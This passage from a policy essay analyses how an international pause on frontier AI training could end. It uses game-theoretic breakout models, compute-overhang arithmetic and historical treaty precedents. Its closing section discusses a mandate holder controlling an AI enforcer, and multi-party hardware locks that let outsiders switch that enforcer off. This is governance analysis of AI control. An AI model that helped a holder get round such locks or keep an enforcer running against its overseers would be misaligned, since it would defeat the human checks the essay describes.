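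Without a halt, the world would probably have reached at least as much effective compute by the same date. The particular danger of an overhang is sudden change, which would give safety researchers less time to study each new generation of AI and society less time to get used to it. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggests that not pausing might be better if people knew that progress would catch up afterward. That conclusion seems too strong if researchers can make real progress on alignment during the halt.

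### Gan's agreement clock

Growing compute can also undermine a halt before it ends. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months ahead of the other. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips, doubling their total every six months. If the follower breaks the agreement after two years, it starts with the same AI as on the first day but 16 times as many chips. Its own research then runs four times as fast, under the model's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

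This is why the time the follower needs to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to 5.74 within two years. The drop is less than fourfold because the follower at first makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and extra chips don't speed that up.

Gan then works out when the two governments would stop finding the agreement worthwhile. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1. Let *c* be the chance of a timely discovery. Cheating doesn't pay if

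3.2 − 2.2*c* ≤ 2.5,

so *c* must be at least 0.32. If discoveries arrive at an average rate of *m* a month during a catch-up time of *w* months, *c* is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), and the inspectors need *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*. Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring but gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept at most *m* = 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both requirements hold only if *w* is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the governments wouldn't think it worth the price.

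| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The 31.8 figure has a different cause from the others. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 the remaining 4.2 months are too short for a secret project to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. A known end date can therefore make secret cheating less attractive in the final months, although Gan's game doesn't include a value for what happens then.

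The catch-up time falls because compute grows, but the dates depend on numbers Gan chose. He had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and control, and he says the monitoring costs are illustrative. He also assumes being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts in month 36 and is still the first to reach AI better than human experts. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

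His rate of compute growth is also higher than the latest measurement. For two countries with equal capability, where a 12-month lead would be decisive, his formula for the last supportable month is

(1/*γ*) ln[(*e*^(12*γ*) − 1) / (*e*^(6.89*γ*) − 1)],

where *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research speed. This gives month 12.4 if compute grows fourfold a year. With Epoch AI's 2.6-fold growth, it gives month 16.6.

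Cooperation also depends on how dangerous a government thinks a race would be. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones in his simulation, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart is not credible. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable.

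An AI enforcer that stopped breakouts by itself wouldn't depend on what two governments were willing to pay inspectors. But it too would have less time to act as the chips accumulated.

Gan's simulation also compares a race between two countries to a 24-month mutual pause with safety research. If the first country to finish ends the danger for both, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If both continue to the end, the pause lowers it only from 99 percent to 79 percent, because the follower does less effective safety work. These results include the growth in compute during the pause, so an overhang doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a halt. But the benefit can be small if a less careful country is free to finish its own project afterwards.

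### Would the overhang really appear?

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear examples, only partial ones. Land speed records, for instance, jumped after a period of slower progress, but the faster growth didn't last, and few people work on breaking them. The lack of clear precedents makes a sudden jump in AI less likely than the simple multiplication suggests. But it is weak evidence about a worldwide mandate, because few technologies have had an enforced halt while their main input kept getting cheaper.

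AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models. In one, a paused company quickly returns to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old speed and stays behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere in between. It also asks whether the restrictions would end suddenly or gradually, which the drafters of a charter can partly control.

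Chipmakers might invest less during a halt, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. *Against argument from overhang risk* cites an earlier chip shortage as evidence that a pause wouldn't create an overhang large enough to remove nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. A commenter replied that three more generations of chips, each four times better, would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing power.

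The risk of restarting the race depends largely on whether existing AI products stay on sale during the restrictions. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A ban on large training runs would remove only part of this demand, because companies would still need chips to serve customers. They would also have a reason to keep buying chips if they expected the ban to end soon.

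A mandate could limit the supply of AI chips directly. Article VI of the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets the Executive Council cap annual production, allowing for replacements and modest expansion. MIRI's team notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a cap could hold down the total number in use fairly quickly. But if the United States and China can't agree on the cap, production continues and the overhang grows.

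The team also considers closing the chip factories and scrapping existing chips. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. But the team prefers to let people keep using today's AI, and this measure would also make any hidden stock of chips more valuable, since nobody else would have many.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers' first halt to testing is a useful comparison because they kept designing weapons during it. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The halt would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to start. The United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before that deadline. The Soviet Union tested until 3 November, then stopped. Britain also joined the moratorium, which had no inspections.

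The United States extended its promise not to conduct nuclear tests once, to the end of 1959. Eisenhower then declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. Nikita Khrushchev had said that the Soviet Union wouldn't test unless the Western powers did. Neither country tested for another 20 months after the formal American commitment expired.

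In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and set off the first explosion two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet one, but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

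| Year | Nuclear tests by all countries |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 |
| 1958 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3, all French |
| 1961 | 71 |
| 1962 | 178 |
| 1963 | 50 |

There were about 60 nuclear tests a year on average from 1959 to 1963, slightly more than in 1957. By this rough measure, the moratorium mostly moved tests into 1958 and 1962 instead of preventing them. The number of tests is a poor measure of how much scientists learned from them, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the moratorium. Still, the pattern fits the model in which paused programmes catch up better than the one in which they stay behind.

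Khrushchev resumed testing when he thought he would gain from it, not because of the expiry at the end of 1959. The two governments had neither settled their conflict nor agreed on inspections. The moratorium's weakness was that one side could prepare in secret and leave the other months behind. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

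In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They could detect most violations from outside each other's territory, and they could still develop weapons. An AI mandate might likewise give way to a narrower restriction that is easier to check. But a nuclear test was dangerous mainly because of its fallout and what it taught a government, whereas the first forbidden training run after a halt could itself cause the catastrophe the mandate was meant to prevent.

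### The naval treaties and the end of 1936

The naval treaties between the world wars are an example of restrictions whose end date everyone knew years in advance. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped dozens of large warships and mostly stopped building new ones. Japan accepted a limit of three fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. The London treaty of 1930 extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and limited American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

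Most of the London treaty expired automatically on 31 December 1936, but the Washington treaty would continue past that date unless a country gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. Japan wanted equality with the British and American navies, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference called to negotiate a replacement.

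Governments were preparing well before the treaties ended. In March 1934 the US Congress authorised enough building to bring the navy up to its treaty limits. Japan began designing the battleship *Yamato* that year, though the ship would be almost twice the permitted size. Japan also built cruisers whose guns could later be replaced with larger ones and support ships that could become aircraft carriers, and it made these conversions after the treaties expired.

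Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could legally do so. Britain, the United States and Japan had started no battleships between 1923 and 1936, then started seven in 1937.

The expiry affected the timing of this naval construction and made ships like the *Yamato* legal, but it didn't create the rivalry. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. Germany, which had never signed the Washington treaty, was rearming. Many battleships were also old and needed replacing. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggests that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation, and finds something like an overhang only in the American fleet.

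Japan would probably not have stayed long in a treaty without an end date. But the fixed date meant that Japan had to give notice by the end of 1934 if it wanted to be free two years later, and it gave every navy the same day to plan for. The two years' notice reduced the chance of a surprise, but it also gave Japan's rivals time to prepare, which made it more likely that the navies would all start building at once.

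Japan lost the naval race it had helped restart. In 1940 the US Congress authorised an enormous fleet expansion that Japanese shipyards couldn't match. Some Japanese officers had warned that the treaty ratio protected Japan, because without it the United States could build far more ships. Restrained states that want an AI mandate to end should consider whether it protects them in the same way from countries with more chips and factories.

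### Preparing for a known date

Most preparations for restarting the AI race would be legal. A company could build data centres to serve customers, hire researchers, collect data and test its methods in small runs below the cap. To start racing, it would only need to change what its chips were running, which would take far less time than converting a support ship into an aircraft carrier. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell a company preparing to race from an ordinary business.

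Suppose AI chips are useful for five years. A company that buys them two years before a certain lapse will have three years to use them for the newly permitted training. Under a mandate with a 5 percent chance of ending each year, the chance that it ends within the chips' lifetime is only

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The fixed date therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to stockpile shortly beforehand than condition-based termination does, but only while the condition-based end is hard to predict. If successful alignment tests suggest that a judge will soon lift the cap, companies can stockpile before that too.

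The preparations also make it harder to extend the mandate. By year 9, companies may have borrowed billions of dollars to build data centres that will pay off only if the cap ends in year 10. They will lobby against any extension. A government that sees its rival preparing may doubt that an extension would hold, and begin its own preparations. New START's last days show that extensions can be difficult even when no industry is waiting for the treaty to end.

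A fixed end date gives regulators, as well as companies, time to prepare. Regulators can hire inspectors, write safety rules and test emergency procedures before large training runs become legal. If the restrictions ended without warning, regulators would lose this time, while companies with spare chips could start training immediately.

### Raising the cap in steps

The obvious remedy for an overhang is to release it slowly. Suppose the cap on training compute begins at the size of the largest run anyone could afford, stays there for five years, and then rises by a fixed factor each year. It stops restricting anyone once it overtakes the amount of hardware available. With hardware growth of *g* a year and a cap that rises by a factor of *k*, this takes

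5 ln *g* / ln(*k*/*g*)

years after the halt.

| Hardware growth per year | Cap rises fourfold a year | Cap rises tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 11.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.2 times | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

Gradual lifting can therefore take longer than the halt, because companies keep adding chips while the cap rises. Limiting chip production makes gradual lifting far easier. Either schedule would take longer if the cap began well below the largest possible run, as in MIRI's draft. The calculation also leaves out software improvements. If algorithms improved quickly, the council might have to raise the cap more slowly or even lower it.

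Each increase in the cap also restarts the race on a small scale. If companies know that the cap will rise on 1 January, they can have a training run ready to start that day. The increases need to be small enough that no company can gain a decisive lead by being the first to use one.

The accumulated chips could also help with safety, as in Gan's policy of doing safety research first and developing AI later. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a five-year delay reduces the share of chips needed to follow the original development path by a factor of 119. A company that once needed half its chips for capability research would need about 0.4 percent, and could use many of the others to test and align its models. A company with competitors would have little reason to do this voluntarily, so someone would have to enforce the split.

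Gradual lifting therefore needs an authority that can still enforce the remaining limits after the first relaxation. In the example charter, if the enforcer shuts down in year 10 and the cap ends with it, the lifting must begin several years earlier. If it begins in year 10, someone must still be able to stop a company that exceeds the remaining limits in year 11.

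## How can a date and a condition be combined?

Raising the cap in steps already combines a timetable with a series of tests. Drafters can combine dates and conditions in other ways, each of which guards against a different mistake.

### The earlier or the later of the two

Suppose the charter sets both a date, year 10, and a condition, a judge's finding that alignment is solved. The mandate could end when either is met or only when both are. The date is there in case the judge is wrong. If the judge were always right and prompt, neither version would improve on the condition alone.

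The earlier-of rule limits overstay because it ends the mandate by year 10 even if the judge never declares success. Under the later-of rule, the mandate lasts until at least year 10 even if the judge declares success in year 3, which limits premature exit. Each rule makes the other error more likely. In the lognormal example above, where alignment research takes a median of 10 years and the judge is careful, the earlier-of rule ends the restrictions too soon half the time and never late. The later-of rule never ends them too soon but is 2.6 years late on average.

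Gan promises both a deadline and a ceiling on risk. If safety research is too unproductive for both promises to be kept, ending the mandate at the earlier of the date and the condition preserves the deadline, while ending it at the later of the two preserves the ceiling on risk.

The later-of rule also needs to specify which reviews count. In the earlier example of yearly reviews, an ineffective method had a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten years. If any pass since year 0 counts, the mandate has the same 65 percent chance of ending wrongly in year 10. If only the year 10 review counts, the chance is 10 percent, although it can accumulate again over later years.

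The Iran deal's Transition Day followed an earlier-of rule, while Antarctica's mining ban follows something closer to a later-of rule. The ban comes from the Madrid Protocol, adopted in 1991. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that the ban has no time limit, though many people think it expires after 50 years. Until 2048, lifting it requires the agreement of all the Consultative Parties, the countries that govern Antarctica together. After that, any of them can call a review conference, which can propose lifting the ban if a majority agrees, including three quarters of the 1991 parties. Either way, a legal regime for controlling mining must be in force before the ban can be lifted.

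The date therefore makes the vote easier without removing the condition. An AI charter could copy this, so that a mandate that has lasted too long becomes easier to end as the years pass. But the drafters should check the ratification clause, because a change made at an Antarctic review conference takes effect only after all the 1991 parties have ratified it, so each keeps a veto after 2048.

### Finke's five years

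Finke recommends setting a date by which the parties must accept conditions for relaxing the agreement. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose the conditions and later judge whether they have been met. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

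Finke doesn't explain why he chose five years or two. He bases the idea of writing the details later on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke reverses this order by imposing restrictions first and setting exit conditions later, because AI moves much faster than ozone loss. He also hopes that a few years under the cap will show how the restrictions affect safety research.

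Whaling is a less encouraging precedent than ozone, where two years sufficed. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1986 season. The clause, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes, required a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest". According to IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, the commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a safe way to set catch limits. The commission accepted their method, but it had also decided that an inspection scheme must be in place before whaling resumed. Governments worked on that scheme from 1994 until 2006, when they declared an impasse. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have lifted the moratorium. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority but got 23 votes, with 29 against and 5 abstentions.

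NOAA Fisheries still calls the whaling moratorium a "temporary ban" 40 years after it began (*International Whaling Commission*). Some governments object to whaling whatever the scientists conclude, much as some people would object to superintelligence even if it were aligned. Finke's deadline, even with its extension, would have passed before the whaling scientists had finished their part.

### What if the parties never agree?

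If governments disagree, the whaling ban continues, but Finke's agreement would end. It would have 33 parties: NATO's members and China. If each had an independent 98 percent chance of accepting the proposed conditions, the chance that all of them would is 0.98³³, or 51 percent. At 95 percent each, it is 18 percent. The two-year extension presumably also needs every party to agree, and Finke's proposal has no provision for what happens after year 7. In the lognormal example, there is a 62 percent chance that alignment is still unsolved by then.

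If the agreement lapses by default, requiring the parties' consent protects them from conditions that are too strict but does little to protect them from ones that are too lax. A government that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. A government that fears AI can't make a similar threat, because refusing lax conditions would leave it with no restrictions at all. The conditions that all 33 parties accept are therefore likely to be weak.

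Finke suggests letting a smaller group of parties decide. If five governments each had a 95 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree 77 percent of the time, but any of them could still use the same threat. It might be better to let the organisation's own proposal take effect provisionally if the parties are deadlocked. Neither side could then count on getting its preferred outcome by refusing to agree.

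### Why four months' notice?

Finke explains the four-month notice period more fully than his other numbers. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take 12. If the country matched the four-month record, a signatory that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the cap when the data centre opened. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements he cites.

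A signatory that noticed the building site two months late would be free two months late. The delay might not matter much, since the signatory could have been training at the cap all along. But construction could get faster, as Finke acknowledges, and a number fixed in a charter would not adjust. A safer rule would require a period no longer than the fastest recent construction time, a figure that an outside body could update each year.

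The 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft agreement is meant to give the other parties time to disarm the departing state, whereas Finke wants that state to be able to compete.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A worldwide mandate with a working enforcer would meet that condition. By his reasoning, the restrained states would then have no individual right to withdraw and would depend entirely on the decision in year 5.

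### Steps with a test at each one

A charter can also apply the later-of rule to each increase in the cap. Suppose the cap may rise fourfold once a year, but only after the latest systems pass a test. Going from 10²⁴ to about 10²⁷ FLOP takes five increases. If the test passes safe systems 90 percent of the time, the five increases take 5.6 years on average. A failed test delays one increase instead of the whole exit.

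Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a formal argument for rules of this kind. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad and can't be scaled back. People learn about the danger both by scaling up and by waiting. The regulator caps scaling at the level it would choose itself given the current evidence, and revises the cap as more evidence arrives.

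The company may know more than the regulator and stop below the cap. This does no harm in the model, because the company cares less about the damage, or gains more from success, than society does. If the company chooses to stop, society should therefore want it to stop too. The rule thus gives the regulator the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the result still holds if safety work can make a dangerous technology safe while everyone waits.

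They prove that, for a technology with a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has reason to replace it later. A fixed timetable is not time-consistent, because a regulator that had promised an increase in year 5 would want to break its promise if bad news arrived in year 4.

These results assume that the regulator wants what is best for society and that nobody can exceed the cap. A mandate holder that benefits from staying has a different reason to change the rules. The model also includes only one company, so nobody races to be first after each increase.

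### Three futures

In the first future, researchers solve alignment in year 6 and an honest judge says so. In the second, alignment is still unsolved in year 10. In the third, researchers solve it in year 6, but the holder wants to stay and has appointed a judge who will never admit it. We assume for now that the holder obeys the charter in all three futures.

| Rule | Solved in year 6 | Unsolved in year 10 | Solved in year 6, but the holder wants to stay |
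|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Ends four years late | Ends too soon | Ends four years late |
| Condition alone | Ends on time | Continues | Never ends |
| Earlier of the two | Ends on time | Ends too soon | Ends four years late |
| Later of the two | Ends four years late | Continues | Never ends |
| Year 10, unless a vote extends it | Ends four years late | Continues if the vote passes | Ends four years late if the holder loses the vote |
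| Finke's rule, good conditions agreed by year 5 | Ends on time | Continues | Ends on time if the new organisation is independent |
| Finke's rule, no agreement | Ends a year too soon, or a year late if extended | Has already ended too soon, in year 5 or 7 | Ends a year too soon, or a year late if extended |
| Steps with tests | Cap rises freely from about year 6 | Cap rises only as far as the tests allow | Cap stops rising |
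| Earlier of the two, unless a vote extends the date | Ends on time | Continues if the vote passes | Ends four years late if the holder loses the vote |

Finke's rule does best if everyone agrees on good conditions, and very badly if they don't. The rule in the last row is less demanding. It ends the mandate as soon as the judge finds alignment solved, and otherwise in year 10 unless voters extend it. The rule depends on the voters in two of the three futures, so the mandate's holder must not control them. They could fail by extending the mandate out of habit or by letting a minority block an extension that everyone needs.

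### When every extension passes

Many emergencies have outlived their time limits because renewal became routine. Shorter extensions help less than they seem to. For example, voters might extend the mandate 98 percent of the time while the danger remains and 90 percent of the time after it has passed.

| Length of each extension | Chance of wrongly ending during ten dangerous years | Average overstay once the danger has passed |
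|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 4.8 years |
| 1 year | 18% | 9.5 years |
| 2 years | 10% | 19 years |
| 5 years | 4% | 48 years |

Voting more often gives people more chances to end the mandate, rightly or wrongly, but it doesn't make them better at judging whether the danger has passed. The other remedies try to change the vote itself.

Requiring a larger majority for each extension makes the mandate harder to renew each time, which is dangerous if the threat from AI doesn't fade. The required majority could instead stay the same unless the holder breaks a commitment, such as one to publish every alignment study it starts.

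A different body could also decide each extension, perhaps an assembly of the restrained states, then a scientific panel, then a court. Suppose the holder has a 30 percent chance of capturing any one of them. If a single body decides all three extensions, there is a 30 percent chance that all three are unjustified. With three separate bodies, that chance falls to 0.3³, or about 3 percent. But separate bodies also make a wrongful refusal more likely. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent. The bodies would also need evidence from someone other than the holder, or all three could make the same error.

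The most promising remedy is to take something away from the holder with each extension. In the earlier model of a self-interested holder, a holder with a private gain of 1 or more never left. Suppose the gain starts at 1.2 and each extension removes 0.3. After the first extension, the holder would leave once it was 99 percent sure that leaving was safe, and after the third, once it was 93 percent sure. The founders could first end the commercial exemptions of the holder's own companies, then its sole use of the best AI systems, then its right to appoint inspectors. They should not weaken the enforcer's ability to detect training runs, because that would endanger everyone.

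### When a minority blocks an extension

The World Trade Organization (WTO) recently lost a moratorium that almost all its members wanted to extend. In 1998 they promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films, and they renewed this promise by consensus about every two years (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). As digital trade grew, some developing countries worried about lost revenue, and the need for consensus made each renewal a bargaining chip in other negotiations. In 2024 members agreed that the moratorium would end at their next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

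At that conference, in Cameroon, members disagreed mainly about how long to extend the moratorium. The United States wanted it to last until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. The US trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that 164 members accepted the longer period and that Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. The moratorium expired, although both sides wanted it to continue. In May, Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension.

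The expiry did little immediate harm, because such duties are hard to collect. Groups of 67 and 23 members have also arranged to keep the promise among themselves. The moratorium had lapsed twice before, after conferences that failed over other issues, and members restored it later, once retrospectively. None of this would work for a compute cap, because a single developer outside a smaller group could still cause a catastrophe, and restoring the cap later would not undo training runs carried out during the lapse.

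The European Union handled the same problem differently. From 2022, all 27 governments had to renew its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia alone could have ended it. On 12 December 2025 the EU switched to an emergency article of its treaty that requires only a qualified majority. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, sets out the three conditions for releasing the assets: Russia must end its war, it must pay Ukraine reparations, and its actions must no longer seriously threaten Europe's economy. The freeze continues until the European Commission proposes ending it and a qualified majority votes to do so.

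This removed the single-country veto, but it also removed the recurring vote. Kreilinger describes the freeze as temporary "but possibly indefinitely" so. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the move unlawful, and four other governments reportedly said on record that it should not set a precedent. A mandate holder that expected to lose a renewal vote might find a similar emergency clause to avoid it, so the charter would have to rule out every legal route to an extension other than that vote.

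Drafters can keep the vote but make an extension harder to block. They can require a majority instead of unanimity. If members agree to extend but not for how long, the shortest period proposed could take effect, with a minimum of perhaps six months. That rule would probably have saved the WTO's moratorium. If most members vote to extend but fall short of the required majority, the cap could continue for 90 days while the holder's other privileges stop. The 90-day extension would have to be hard to repeat, or it would become another routine renewal.

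### If the holder controls the enforcing AI

This section has so far assumed that the holder obeys the charter. If the holder controls the enforcer and no longer wants to obey, most of these provisions can't be enforced. The end date, the condition, the renewal vote, the rising majorities and the rotating bodies would make it clear that the holder had broken the rules, but none of them would stop the enforcer. A state could give four months' notice and find its training runs still blocked in month five. Taking away the holder's privileges would also be unenforceable if the holder had to give them up voluntarily.

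The provisions that still have force give other people physical control over something the enforcer needs, such as keys that restrained states might hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions AI chips with hardware locks that need approval from several parties to keep running as one possible mechanism. If a renewal vote failed, those parties could switch the enforcer off by withholding approval.

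Locks of this kind always lapse by default, whatever the charter provides. Even if the charter lasts until alignment is solved, the people with the keys must keep approving the enforcer until then, and if they refuse sooner, the cap ends too early. The last combination in the table suits these locks best because it already ends unless outsiders vote to extend it. The later-of rule suits them worst because a single refusal can defeat its purpose.

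One way to reduce this risk is to have the date end the holder's authority and the condition end the cap. If alignment were unsolved in year 10, the keys would pass control of the enforcer to a second operator, and the cap would stay. If alignment were solved but the first holder had refused to admit it, the second operator could lift the cap.

This requires a successor able to run the enforcer, and no one has tried such a transfer. It also fails if the first holder can defeat the locks or has secretly built a replacement. The founders would have to install the locks and prepare the successor before the enforcer first runs, because afterwards the first holder could refuse both.
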